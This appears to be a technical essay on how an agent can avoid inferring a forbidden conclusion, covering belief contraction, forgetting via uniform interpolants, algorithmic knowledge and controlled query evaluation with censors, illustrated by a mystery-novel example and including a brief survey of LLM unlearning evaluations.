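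1. Find every maximal subset of K that does not imply f, meaning a subset that would imply f if it contained any further sentence of K. These subsets are called remainders.
2. Select the best remainder, or several equally good ones.
3. Keep the sentences that belong to all the selected remainders.

The theory takes the selection of remainders as given, and its results hold for every possible selection. It does not specify what makes one remainder better than another.

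Sven Ove Hansson adapted the construction to finite belief bases. The agent removes sentences from the base and then believes whatever follows from the rest. This fits the test example better, because the agent holds the seven premises independently and derives c, d and g from them. An agent that gives up a→c has no other reason to believe c, so it stops believing c too.

### Eight ways to stop believing f

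A contraction has to break both routes to f. Since a and a→c belong to both, removing either one is enough. Otherwise the agent has to remove c→g or g→f from the shorter route, and b, b→d or (c∧d)→f from the longer one, which gives six more possibilities.

| Premises removed | Permitted sentences kept | Permitted sentences lost |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | c, g, c∧d |
| a→c | d | c, g, c∧d |
| c→g and b | c | d, g, c∧d |
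| c→g and b→d | c | d, g, c∧d |
| c→g and (c∧d)→f | c, d, c∧d | g |
| g→f and b | c, g | d, c∧d |
| g→f and b→d | c, g | d, c∧d |
| g→f and (c∧d)→f | c, d, g, c∧d | None |

All eight removals are minimal, since putting back any removed premise would make f follow again. There are several because if f is false, it follows logically that at least one of the seven premises is false, but not which one.

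Counting premises is a poor way to choose a remainder. Removing only the premise a gives up the fewest premises but loses three of the four permitted sentences. Only the last row keeps all four, and it gives up the two conditionals that mention f. Refusing to choose is even worse, because an agent that kept only what all eight remainders share would be left with no premises, since each is missing from at least one remainder.

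The number of remainders can also grow quickly. If f follows from each of ten separate pairs of premises, the agent can drop either premise from each pair, which gives 1,024 remainders to choose from.

Whoever performs the contraction must know which premises lead to f. If the agent performs it, the agent reaches the forbidden conclusion in order to give it up, and must then also forget why it dropped g→f. A designer can avoid this by contracting the base before the agent starts to reason.

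After the contraction in the last row, the agent can reason without restriction. Its beliefs are closed, so it cannot believe ¬¬f, f∧a or any set of sentences that together entail f. It can truthfully say that it does not know whether f, and it still understands the question. But the designer has to repeat the contraction whenever the agent learns a premise that leads to f, such as d→f.

### Recovery

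In a language with only the six atoms of the test example, contracting the closed set K produces 32 remainders, compared with eight for the base. Each remainder of K consists of the sentences that are true both when every atom is true and in one added combination of truth values where f is false, and there are 32 such combinations. If f is the only false atom in the added combination, the remainder contains exactly what the agent believes after the contraction in the last row of the table.

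The AGM theory's recovery principle requires an agent that contracts by f and later relearns f to regain everything it gave up. The principle holds for K because f→a is true wherever f is false, so an agent that gives up a in order to give up f still believes f→a, and regains a when it relearns f.

Hansson rejected recovery, and the novel shows why. Suppose the reader gives up her belief that the gardener's boots are wet in order to stop believing that he is the murderer. By recovery, she must still believe that if he is the murderer, his boots are wet. When the last chapter names him as the murderer, she concludes that his boots are wet, even if the chapter never mentions them. Contracting a belief base avoids this. If the reader removes a from her base, the remaining premises do not imply f→a, so learning f does not restore a. The removal in the last row does satisfy recovery, because f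 implies both of the missing conditionals.

### Deleting facts from language models

Researchers who try to delete facts from language models face the same problem. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Ruihan Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a deleted fact still follows from facts that a model retains. They built a synthetic dataset of family relationships and biographies, with rules for deriving some facts from others. They tested four methods on four models, deleting one fact at a time, and measured how much of a minimal set of necessary deletions each method made and how many other facts survived. The methods either left much of the necessary set in place or deleted many irrelevant facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Rongzhe Wei and colleagues (2025) followed up by representing related facts as a graph, with a score for the model's confidence in each, and having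 another language model judge whether the deleted fact could be inferred from them. They found that the usual tests overestimate how well deletion works.

### Forgetting a vocabulary

Contraction removes a sentence and keeps the words in it, whereas forgetting removes a word and every sentence that needs it. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2014), in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, trace the operation to Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter's work in 1994, and before that to George Boole's "eliminations of middle terms" in 1854. To forget an atom p in a sentence φ, replace p with "true" throughout φ, replace it with "false" in a second copy, and join the two results with "or":

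∃p φ = φ[p/true] ∨ φ[p/false]

The result is the strongest consequence of φ that does not depend on p. Let φ be the conjunction of the seven premises in the test example, and let the agent forget f:

1. If f is true, then g→f and (c∧d)→f are true automatically. The other five premises remain, and together they are equivalent to a∧b∧c∧d∧g.
2. If f is false, g→f requires g to be false. But the other premises imply g, so this copy is contradictory.
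3. Joining the two copies with "or" leaves a∧b∧c∧d∧g.

The agent still knows a, b, c, d and g, and everything that follows from them. The only original premises it has lost are the two conditionals that mention f. Under atom-generated awareness, an agent unaware of f has the same explicit beliefs but still holds the two conditionals implicitly.

Logicians know the result of forgetting as a uniform interpolant. Let σ be the set of atoms that the agent may keep. According to Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, a sentence χ is the uniform interpolant of φ for σ if it meets three conditions:

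- φ implies χ.
- χ contains only atoms in σ.
- If φ implies a sentence ψ, and every atom that φ and ψ share is in σ, then χ implies ψ.

The more familiar Craig interpolant depends on a particular consequence ψ of φ. The interpolant follows from φ, implies ψ, and contains only atoms that φ and ψ share. A single uniform interpolant does this for every suitable ψ. In propositional logic, every sentence has a uniform interpolant for each σ, unique up to logical equivalence.

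The third condition allows ψ to contain new atoms, so the designer doesn't have to recompute χ when the agent learns something that doesn't mention f. Suppose the agent learns θ, and φ and θ together imply ψ, where neither θ nor ψ mentions f. Then φ implies θ→ψ. By the third condition, χ implies θ→ψ too, so the agent can infer ψ from χ and θ.

Koopmann and colleagues also describe a way to compute the interpolant by resolution. One first writes the premises as clauses, which are disjunctions of atoms and negated atoms. For example, g→f becomes ¬g∨f. Forgetting f then takes two steps:

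1. For every pair of clauses where one contains f and the other ¬f, add a new clause made up of everything else in the two.
2. Delete every clause that contains f or ¬f.

No clause in the test example contains ¬f, so step 1 adds nothing, and step 2 deletes the two conditionals. The procedure never derives f. It only needs the symbol to eliminate, whereas a program that contracts the base has to find which premises imply f.

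### Consequences that survive without f

Suppose the novel reader also believes f→h, where h is "the nephew is innocent". As a clause, f→h is ¬f∨h, so step 1 now has something to combine:

| Clause with f | Clause with ¬f | New clause | As a conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬g∨f | ¬f∨h | ¬g∨h | g→h |
| ¬c∨¬d∨f | ¬f∨h | ¬c∨¬d∨h | (c∧d)→h |

Step 2 then deletes the three conditionals that mention f. The reader no longer has any belief about whether the gardener is the murderer, but she still believes g and g→h, from which she infers that the nephew is innocent.

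A uniform interpolant must by definition imply h, whichever algorithm computes it, because the original premises imply h and h does not mention f. If the designer instead contracts the base by removing g→f and (c∧d)→f, the conditional f→h stays, but the base no longer implies f or h.

| | After forgetting f | After removing g→f and (c∧d)→f |
|---|---|---|
| Believes c, d, g and c∧d | Yes | Yes |
| Believes h | Yes | No |
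| Believes f→h | No | Yes |
| Can wonder whether f is true | No | Yes |

Forgetting is therefore better if h belongs to the permitted region, and contraction is better if the agent should not benefit from f in any way. A designer could also make the agent forget h, but the agent would then lose all its other beliefs about whether the nephew is innocent.

The same property matters when someone uses forgetting to keep a secret. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, consider the owner of a knowledge base who wants to publish it without revealing anything about a private vocabulary. They suggest publishing the uniform interpolant, because it contains as much information as possible about the remaining vocabulary. But this protects the secret only from readers who do not already know how the two vocabularies are connected. In the test example, the published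 sentences would include g, and anyone who knew g→f from another source could infer f.

Su and colleagues use forgetting to work out what one agent knows about another's knowledge, without the first agent losing any knowledge of her own. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message and receives his acknowledgement. Both know that Bob receives the message only if Alice sent it, that he sends an acknowledgement only if he received the message, and that Alice receives an acknowledgement only if Bob sent one. Bob can observe only whether he received the message and whether he acknowledged it. To find out what he has observed, Alice takes everything she knows and forgets the variables he cannot observe. This leaves the facts that he received the message and acknowledged it. From these and the rules they both know, she can infer that he knows she sent the message, but not that he knows his acknowledgement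 arrived.

A program could do the same with the test example. One component would store all seven premises and compute the interpolant, and another would reason from the interpolant alone. The program as a whole would hold g→f and infer g but not f. Whether this counts as selective non-inference depends on whether the agent is the whole program or a single component. The reasoning component has only five of the premises, so no single component both has all seven and reasons from them.

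### When the remaining vocabulary defines f

Eliminating a word does not eliminate its content if other words can express it. Ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, give the example of "taller than" and "tallest". Given some obvious axioms, a person is the tallest in a group exactly if nobody in the group is taller. Someone who forgot the word "tallest" but kept "taller than" could therefore still express who was tallest. The reverse does not hold, because in a group of three, knowing who is tallest does not determine which of the other two is taller.

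Definability has two precise senses. An atom p is explicitly definable from a vocabulary σ under φ if φ implies p↔ψ for some sentence ψ that uses only σ. It is implicitly definable if any two models of φ that agree about everything in σ also agree about p. If p is explicitly definable, it is also implicitly definable. Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic in 1953, and it also holds for propositional logic. According to *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026), Beth found his theorem by reflecting on Alessandro Padoa's method for showing that a term has no definition, which is to find two models that agree on all the other terms but not on this one. Beth's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists whenever a term has no definition.

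In the test example, f is trivially definable because the premises imply f, and so also imply that f is equivalent to any logical truth, such as a∨¬a. To see whether the remaining vocabulary can express what f means, we have to consider only the five conditionals, without the facts a and b.

Under these five conditionals, f is not definable from a, b, c, d and g. The conditionals are all true in a model where all six atoms are false, and also in a model where only f is true. These models differ only in f, so the result follows by Padoa's method.

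Now add f→g, "if the gardener is the murderer, he lied about his evening". With g→f, this makes f equivalent to g, so g defines f. In more complicated cases the definition may be harder to spot, but Koopmann and colleagues show how to obtain one from a Craig interpolant. For this example:

1. Let φ be the conjunction of the six conditionals, and let φ′ be a copy with a new atom f′ in place of f.
2. Since the other atoms settle the truth value of f, φ∧f implies φ′→f′.
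3. A Craig interpolant for this implication can use only the shared atoms a, b, c, d and g. The sentence g is one, because φ∧f implies g, and g implies φ′→f′.
4. From the first of these implications, φ implies f→g. From the second, φ′ implies g→f′, so φ implies g→f. Together these make g a definition of f.

Forgetting an atom that has a definition means replacing it with its definition. If φ implies f↔ψ, then φ is equivalent to f↔ψ together with a copy of φ in which ψ replaces f. Forgetting f removes f↔ψ and leaves the copy. Among the six conditionals, (c∧d)→f becomes (c∧d)→g, while g→f and f→g both become g→g, which is trivial.

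Everything that would have followed from f therefore follows from g. If the agent later learns that the gardener's boots are wet, it infers c and then g, and it can use g for any decision that depended on f. It can no longer express that the gardener is the murderer, but it can still distinguish situations where he is from those where he is not. To prevent this, the designer would have to eliminate g as well, even though g is permitted.

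Even when the remaining vocabulary can't define f, it can approximate it. Su and colleagues use Lin's notion of a weakest sufficient condition, the weakest sentence in a chosen vocabulary that implies f given the background knowledge. The strongest necessary condition is the strongest sentence in that vocabulary that f implies given the same knowledge. Under the original five conditionals, the weakest sufficient condition for f in terms of a, b, c, d and g is g, while the strongest necessary condition is trivial. The agent can therefore express something that would guarantee the gardener is the murderer, but nothing that would rule it out. Adding f→g makes both conditions equivalent to g.

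### Whether an interpolant exists, and how large it is

Forgetting f takes almost no computation in the test example, but harder cases can take much more. If m clauses contain f and n contain ¬f, combining them in pairs can produce as many as m×n new clauses, and eliminating further atoms can multiply them again. The formula with "true" and "false" doesn't avoid this growth, because the number of copies doubles with every atom. Koopmann and colleagues point out that forgetting is easy if a sentence is a disjunction of conjunctions, none of which contains both an atom and its negation, because one can then just delete the unwanted atoms. But converting a sentence to this form can make it exponentially longer.

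No known method always avoids exponential growth. Koopmann and colleagues prove that the uniform interpolants of propositional logic can always be kept to polynomial size if and only if NP ⊆ P/poly. This would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check could be solved by circuits of polynomial size, with a separate circuit for each input length. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, but proving that some interpolants must be larger than polynomial would also prove that P ≠ NP.

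The test example belongs to an easier class because it consists of Horn clauses, which contain at most one atom without a negation sign. Wang (2015) shows in *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* that the result of forgetting atoms in a set of Horn clauses can still be expressed in Horn clauses, so a program can keep using the fast methods that exist for them. Checking is also easier. Testing whether a set of clauses really depends on a given atom takes polynomial time for Horn clauses but is co-NP-complete in general. Testing whether one set is the correct result of forgetting atoms in another is still co-NP-complete for Horn clauses, but in general it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

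If the agent also has beliefs about what it or others know, whether it can forget an atom depends on the epistemic logic. Wang and Fang (2026), in *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics*, report earlier proofs that uniform interpolants always exist in several standard logics, including K, T and S5. In K4 and S4 they do not always exist, although Craig interpolants do. They may also fail to exist when a logic includes common knowledge, which covers what everyone knows, what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Wang and Fang prove that uniform interpolants always exist in six logics with distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. In three of these logics, the interpolant may need deeper nesting than the original sentence. A sentence with k+1 levels of "knows that" has an interpolant with 2k+1 levels.

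First-order logic, which adds quantifiers and relations, does not always have uniform interpolants. Ten Cate and Comer give a short proof. Let φ state that a relation R puts all objects in a linear order with no first or last member. Only an infinite collection can have such an order, so φ implies that there are at least two objects, at least three, and so on. None of these consequences mentions R. A uniform interpolant that forgets R would have to be a single sentence that does not mention R, follows from φ, and implies all of these consequences. No first-order sentence meets these conditions. According to ten Cate and Comer, Craig said that he found his interpolation theorem after failing to prove uniform interpolation for first-order logic.

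No program can decide for every first-order sentence and vocabulary whether a uniform interpolant exists. A Craig interpolant exists whenever a first-order sentence φ entails another, ψ, but Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable function of the lengths of φ and ψ bounds the length of the shortest one.

Most description logics are decidable fragments of first-order logic. People use them to write ontologies, which are formal accounts of the concepts in a field such as medicine. Two important ones are EL, which has conjunction and "there is" but no negation, and ALC, which adds negation, disjunction and "for all". Even EL ontologies can lack uniform interpolants. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an ontology states that every human is an animal and that every animal has a parent that is an animal. After forgetting "animal", the ontology should still imply that every human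 has a parent, that every human has a parent who has a parent, and so on without end. No finite set of statements about humans and parents implies exactly this.

| Logic | Do uniform interpolants always exist? | Deciding whether one exists | Size in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Yes | Not needed | Polynomial only if NP ⊆ P/poly |
| First-order | No | Undecidable | No computable limit |
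| EL | No | ExpTime-complete | Triple exponential |
| ALC | No | 2ExpTime-complete | Triple exponential |

Lutz and Wolter (2011) proved the results for ALC in *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics*. Their lower bound on size also showed that an earlier algorithm is not always correct, because its output is at most double exponential.

Jung and colleagues explain the triple exponential with an EL ontology that uses auxiliary concepts to count in binary. With n binary digits, it can count the levels of a branching tree of depth 2ⁿ. Each leaf is one of two kinds, and the ontology implies that the root belongs to a concept B whichever kinds the leaves are. If the agent forgets the concepts used for counting, it can no longer describe all these trees at once and needs a separate statement for each. A tree of depth 2ⁿ has 2 to the power 2ⁿ leaves,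 and each leaf doubles the number of trees. For n = 2 this gives 65,536 statements, and for n = 3 it gives 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

Programs such as LETHE and FAME can often compute interpolants even for large, realistic ontologies. Jung and colleagues describe three options for when no interpolant exists. A program can keep only the consequences up to a certain depth of nesting, such as three generations of parents. It can use a more expressive language with an operator for endless repetition. It can also introduce an auxiliary concept D and state that every human is a D and that every D has a parent that is a D. This last option preserves all the right consequences, but only because D does exactly what "animal" did, so the program has renamed the concept instead of forgetting it.

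## Algorithms and censors that withhold listed conclusions

Contraction and forgetting remove premises before the agent reasons. A designer could instead keep the premises and use a program that withholds f whenever a question would reveal it. The logic of algorithmic knowledge describes what an agent with such a program knows. Controlled query evaluation, a branch of database theory, addresses the harder problem of keeping f from a listener who might infer it by combining the other answers.

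### Knowledge as the answer "Yes"

*Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, divides an agent's state into its data and the algorithm it applies to that data. Given a sentence φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent explicitly knows φ if and only if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, though φ may be true or false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. Implicit knowledge keeps its standard truth condition. Two blackjack players who have seen the same cards can therefore differ in what they explicitly know if one has a better algorithm.

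The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Otherwise, every agent would count as knowing whether φ is true, because either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right about φ. An agent with both programs still knows nothing about φ unless it knows which one to use.

An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only to sentences the agent implicitly knows, and "No" only to sentences it does not implicitly know. It is complete if it never answers "?". An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound but useless. In the test example the agent implicitly knows f, so "No" would be unsound, and "Yes" would amount to explicit knowledge of f. A sound algorithm can therefore withhold f only by answering "?".

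Halpern and colleagues also define completeness for a chosen set of sentences, which gives an exact meaning to "reasoning fully in the permitted region". Suppose that the data are the seven premises, and that the program has already applied modus ponens to the five that do not mention f, so it has found that a, b, c, d and g are all true. It then answers questions as follows:

1. If φ is one of the seven premises, answer "Yes".
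2. If φ contains only the atoms a, b, c, d and g, work out its truth value with all five atoms true. Answer "Yes" if φ is true and "No" if it is false.
3. Answer "?" to everything else.

This algorithm is sound, and it is complete for all sentences about the five atoms. It passes the test, including the stricter version of the third condition, because it returns "?" for ¬¬f, f∧a and c→f as well as for f. The agent can repeat g→f but never use it, as when a designer removes every reasoning step that takes g→f as a premise.

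Konolige's distinction between filtering conclusions and avoiding them applies here too. A program that derived f and then filtered its output could give the same answers as this algorithm, and the definition of explicit knowledge depends only on the answers. Halpern and colleagues show that this approach is close to awareness logic. If an agent counts as aware of φ whenever its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No", then for a sound algorithm, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. The algorithm generates the awareness set, but the logic still doesn't specify how.

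In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella derives the algorithm from a set of deduction rules, much as in Konolige's model, and applies the rules to the agent's observations. His main example is an adversary who intercepts messages. The adversary can take a message apart, or decrypt it with the right key, but has no rule for breaking a code. Such an agent lacks a conclusion only if it cannot derive it, so it never computes a conclusion and then suppresses it. But new observations can only add conclusions, so any of them might complete a derivation of f.

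The agent's algorithm is part of its state, so for every φ the agent implicitly knows whether it explicitly knows φ. As with an awareness set, a designer can let the agent explicitly know that it lacks explicit knowledge of f, but not that it implicitly knows f.

### Whether a withheld answer is a missing belief

Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, connects algorithms with action by adding a condition to Stalnaker's view of belief. On that view, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This makes belief closed under entailment, so Soysal also requires that the agent be able to compute the information it acts on. Someone can then know the axioms and rules of a system without knowing a theorem, because she cannot compute that it follows. Like Jago, Soysal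 does not think that dividing the mind into fragments explains all such cases.

In a simple version of the idea, an agent believes φ if it would say "Yes" to φ within a few seconds when it wants to answer correctly. For behaviour other than speech, it believes φ if it would act on φ just as readily. By this standard, only some of the programs that answer "?" to f believe f.

One program might derive f, print "?", and then use f to place a bet on the gardener. It believes f but does not report it. Another might derive f and delete it before any other part of the program can use it. Although f was briefly in its memory, this program does not believe f, because it has no disposition to act on it. It would also have to delete everything it inferred from f, such as the nephew's innocence, or it would still act on f indirectly. A third program that never derives f has the same dispositions as the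 second, and so the same beliefs.

This is a reasonable verdict on programs, since explicit beliefs are those an agent can use. More surprisingly, the account implies that the novel reader already believes f, even if the thought has never crossed her mind. She believes g and g→f, and could correctly say, after a moment's thought, whether the gardener did it. Bjerring and Skipper would say instead that she is able to form the belief. If easy access is enough for belief, an agent cannot lack f just by refraining from inferring it. Something has to stop its algorithm from reaching f quickly, and a short time limit would be as unselective as a limit on steps.

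### Policies and censors

Controlled query evaluation, which dates from 1983, is the most developed formal theory of withholding specified consequences. In the version by Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, users put questions to a database without seeing its data. They do know its ontology, which contains general rules such as "if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x". The theory has four main concepts:

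- A policy specifies what has to stay secret.
- A censor is a function that assigns to each question some, all or none of its correct answers.
- A censor preserves confidentiality if the ontology, together with every answer the censor would ever give, does not imply a secret.
- A censor is optimal if it preserves confidentiality and no other censor that does so gives all the same answers and more.

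In one example, the policy protects John's list of friends on a social network. Because friendship is symmetric, the censor has to refuse to list John's friends and also leave John out when someone asks for Bob's friends.

In the test example, suppose a database contains all six atoms as facts and the policy protects f. A friend of the novel reader may ask about any atom or conjunction of atoms. The answers an optimal censor can give her depend on which conditionals she already knows.

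| Conditionals the friend knows | Atoms an optimal censor can reveal |
|---|---|
| All five | b, d |
| Only (c∧d)→f | a, b, g, and either c or d |
| None | a, b, c, d, g |

If the friend knows all five conditionals, she can infer c from a, g from c and f from g, so the censor has to withhold a, c, g and f. It can reveal b and d, which lead to f only in combination with c. Of the four permitted sentences, the censor can still reveal only d.

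A friend who knows none of the conditionals can hear all five atoms, but she might also ask about the conditionals. The seven premises and the four permitted sentences together imply f, so no censor that preserves confidentiality can confirm all eleven. These eleven sentences have ten optimal censors. The one that confirms the most sentences confirms nine and withholds g→f and (c∧d)→f.

So an agent that meets the three conditions of the test could never report all its beliefs under such a censor. The theory also assumes a listener who draws every consequence of what she hears, whereas selective non-inference concerns a reasoner who does not draw one of the consequences.

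Policies can be more flexible than a list of secrets. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) uses rules of the form "if the user knows X, the user must also know Y". In its hospital example, a policy that hides whether there are any admitted patients is absurd, since everyone knows that hospitals have patients. With a rule about the user's knowledge, the hospital can disclose that it has patients while concealing who they are, and can make an exception for patients who have consented. For the novel reader, the rule could be that if she knows f, she must know that she has reached the last chapter, so the ban ends when she gets there.

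### Choosing between optimal censors

If the friend knows only (c∧d)→f, two censors are optimal. One reveals c and withholds d, and the other does the opposite. Neither gives more answers, and the policy gives no reason to prefer one.

The choice arises because the conditional has two conditions. Cuenca Grau and colleagues show that the optimal censor is unique if the ontology and the policy are tree-shaped (a restriction on how their variables connect) and each rule has only one condition. Every fact that leads to a secret then does so by itself, so the censor has no choice about which facts to withhold.

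A system can let the order of the user's questions decide which conclusions it withholds. In *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) propose answering truthfully for as long as possible, which is called the "longest honeymoon" property. If the friend asks about c first, the system answers "Yes" and later says it doesn't know whether d is true. If she asks about d first, she learns d but not c. Bonatti and colleagues argue that the order of someone's questions is the best available evidence of what matters to them, and that a system cannot predict what they will ask next. The system has to treat friends who might share answers as a single user.

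Cima and colleagues avoid choosing between the optimal censors by giving only the answers that all of them allow. The friend then learns a, b and g, but not c or d. This treats the two censors equally but tells her less than either would. In the version with eleven sentences, she would learn nothing, because each sentence is missing from at least one of the ten optimal censors.

### What a refusal reveals

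Suppose the system never lies, and replies "I won't tell you" only when a truthful answer would reveal a secret. Then a refusal also reveals the secret. If f did not follow from the data, the system could safely reply "I don't know", so a friend who asks about f and is refused can conclude that the gardener is the murderer.

This is an instance of a general conflict. One would like a truthful censor to have three properties: its answers never imply a secret, it refuses only when it has to, and a database with no secrets could always have produced the same answers. No truthful censor can have all three:

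1. Let the database contain only f, let f be the secret, and let someone ask about f.
2. "Yes" would reveal the secret, and "I don't know" would be a lie. The censor has to refuse.
3. By the third property, some database that does not imply f must also lead to a refusal.
4. For that database, "I don't know" is true and reveals nothing. A censor that refuses only when it has to would therefore say it, which contradicts step 3.

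The system can hide a listed conclusion by lying, saying "I don't know" when it does know, or by refusing to answer more often than necessary. A person who always says "I never discuss endings", whether or not she has worked out the ending, reveals nothing by saying it.

The same applies to the answer "?". A program that returned "?" for f only when f followed from its premises would in effect confirm f. The three-step algorithm given earlier avoids this fault because it returns "?" for f whatever the premises imply. An agent running the faulty program could also infer f itself if it knew how the program worked and noticed the "?".

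### Indistinguishability

In *A False Sense of Security*, Bonatti distinguishes two standards of confidentiality. The simple standard requires that no secret follow from the answers and the visible part of the ontology. The stronger standard, indistinguishability, requires the system to behave exactly as it would if its data contained no secrets. He includes Cuenca Grau and colleagues among those who use the simple standard, and argues that this standard fails against an attacker who knows how the protection works. Often no two databases produce the same censored version, so such an attacker can recover the original from the censored version.

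The test example shows how the standards differ. Suppose the friend knows only (c∧d)→f, and the system gives exactly the answers that every optimal censor allows and otherwise says "I don't know". She asks about c, then d, then c∨d. The table covers the four combinations of c and d being in the data or not, with f in the data only if both are.

| Facts in the database | c | d | c∨d |
|---|---|---|---|
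| c and d | Don't know | Don't know | Yes |
| Only c | Yes | Don't know | Yes |
| Only d | Don't know | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |

In the first row, one optimal censor reveals c and the other reveals d, so c∨d follows from what either reveals. The answers meet the simple standard, because c∨d and (c∧d)→f do not imply f. But no other row has the same three answers, so a friend who knows how the system works can conclude that c and d are both true, and so f is true too.

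Cima and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that this way of answering satisfies indistinguishability for conjunctive questions but not for questions containing "or". They fix this by answering only from the facts that all the optimal censors reveal. In the first row, neither c nor d is revealed by every censor, so the answer to c∨d becomes "I don't know". The first row then looks the same as the last, in which the database contains no secret.

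The longest honeymoon also passes the test. If the friend asks about c first, she hears "Yes" to c, "I don't know" to d and "Yes" to c∨d, just as she would if the database contained only c. Bonatti and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the ontology, the list of possible secrets and the algorithm, and lacks only the data. They compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

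### Hiding f and not deriving it

All these guarantees concern the listener, and the system itself may have f the whole time. Cuenca Grau and colleagues define a censor as a function that selects from the correct answers, so whatever computes those answers can derive f before the censor removes it. Cima and colleagues state that a system following such a policy does not disclose the inference "even if the inference has occurred".

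A designer could move the censor inside the agent, between the stored premises and the reasoning component, much as in the two-component program that forgets f. The reasoning component could then never infer f, even if it drew every logical consequence of the answers it received.

However, the reasoner would again lack some of the premises, since it could receive at most nine of the eleven sentences. To receive all eleven without inferring f, it would need a gap in its own reasoning, such as a missing step from g and g→f to f. That gap would prevent the inference without the censor. Controlled query evaluation therefore gives a precise account of secrecy and a good method for choosing which premises to withhold, but it does not describe a reasoner that has all seven premises and does not infer f.

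Conversely, an agent with a missing inference step may believe g and g→f without believing f. If it tells anyone who asks that it believes both premises, a listener can then infer f.

### Who decides which answers lead to f

Before a system gives an answer, it has to check that the answer is harmless. As with contraction, an agent that does this check itself reaches f in the process. A separate component can do the check instead, but f is then still somewhere in the system.

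The checker can avoid drawing the conclusion if it checks only how sentences are logically related. The sentences g and g→f together imply f whether or not anyone believes them. A designer can therefore list dangerous combinations without knowing which sentences are true or learning who the murderer is. But there are infinitely many such combinations, so a finite list must use general patterns, and applying these may take a lot of computation.

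After each new premise, the design with two clusters needs to test whether a set of sentences implies f. In propositional logic, this test is co-NP-complete. In the worst case, a program may have to check every combination of truth values, and 300 propositional variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In first-order logic, whether a set of sentences implies f is undecidable. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of f if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. A censor must establish that no proof exists before it releases an answer, and no program can do this in every case. Any program that safely censors first-order sentences must therefore withhold some harmless ones forever.

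Cuenca Grau et al. and Cima et al. have more precise results for the weaker languages that databases mostly use. A view is an altered copy of the data, in which anonymous stand-ins may replace real names. The censor gives only correct answers that also follow from the view. Datalog is a language of rules with no "or" in their conclusions, and DL-Lite is a family of simple description logics designed for large datasets.

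| Language | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Datalog | Decide whether an optimal view exists | Undecidable |
| Datalog, guarded and tree-shaped | Build an optimal view | Exponential time, but polynomial in the amount of data |
| Datalog, multi-linear and tree-shaped | Build an optimal view | Polynomial time |
| DL-Lite with any epistemic dependencies | Answer a yes-or-no question | co-NP-complete in the amount of data |
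| DL-Lite with acyclic epistemic dependencies | Answer a yes-or-no question | In AC⁰ in the amount of data |

A Datalog rule is guarded if one of its conditions mentions all its variables, and multi-linear if every condition does.

An optimal view may not exist even in a simple case. Suppose the data contain only the fact that one object bears a relation R to itself, and the secret is that R leads from one object to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. The three objects need not be distinct, so the single loop makes the secret true. For every number n, the censor can safely confirm that there is a sequence of length n in which each object bears R to all later ones. But a view with m objects can contain such a sequence of length m+1 only if an object repeats. That object then bears R to itself, which reveals the secret. So any finite view that keeps the secret withholds some harmless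 answers.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging for practical use, because AC⁰ is a very low complexity class and a system can rewrite each question as an ordinary database query that already accounts for the policy. The policy is acyclic if its rules and the ontology never lead from a concept back to itself through a policy rule. Marconi, Ricci and Rosati (2025), in *Controlled Query Evaluation under Epistemic Dependencies*, implemented a rewriting method for a related class of policies, and it proved practicable in their experiments in two settings.

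These results measure how difficulty changes as the data grow while the ontology, the policy and the question stay fixed. They suit a hospital with millions of records and a few dozen rules. They are less informative about an agent that keeps learning new conditionals, because its set of rules also grows.

### Tests that are cheap but too cautious

A designer can save computation by using a test that sometimes makes mistakes, if the application can tolerate them. Halpern and colleagues discuss a fast test for implication based on Levesque's logic of explicit belief. For sentences in a suitable standard form, it runs in polynomial time and every implication it reports is correct, but it misses some. These misses are harmless in a program that answers questions, which just returns "?" more often, but each one could cause a leak in a censor.

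A censor needs a test that never misses a real implication, even if it sometimes reports one that does not exist. One such test uses a single combination of truth values in which f is false. The censor releases a sentence only if it is true in that combination, and checking this takes little longer than reading the sentence. The released sentences cannot imply f, however many there are, because they are all true together while f is false.

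In the test example, the natural choice is the combination in which only f is false. The censor then releases the five premises that do not mention f and all four permitted sentences, but not g→f or (c∧d)→f. The combination must also make unrelated sentences true or false. Let k again be "the butler is left-handed". If k is true in the chosen combination, the censor withholds k→f even from someone who doesn't know which hand the butler uses, although k→f by itself would do no harm.

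A designer can also protect a secret by overestimating what the listener knows. Bonatti and Sauro's *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies* uses safe approximations of an attacker's background knowledge to make secure views easier to build. For the friend who knows only (c∧d)→f, the designer might assume that she knows all five conditionals. The designer then doesn't have to find out what she knows, and f stays secret, but the censor can release only two atoms, b and d, instead of four.

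### Restrictions prepared in advance

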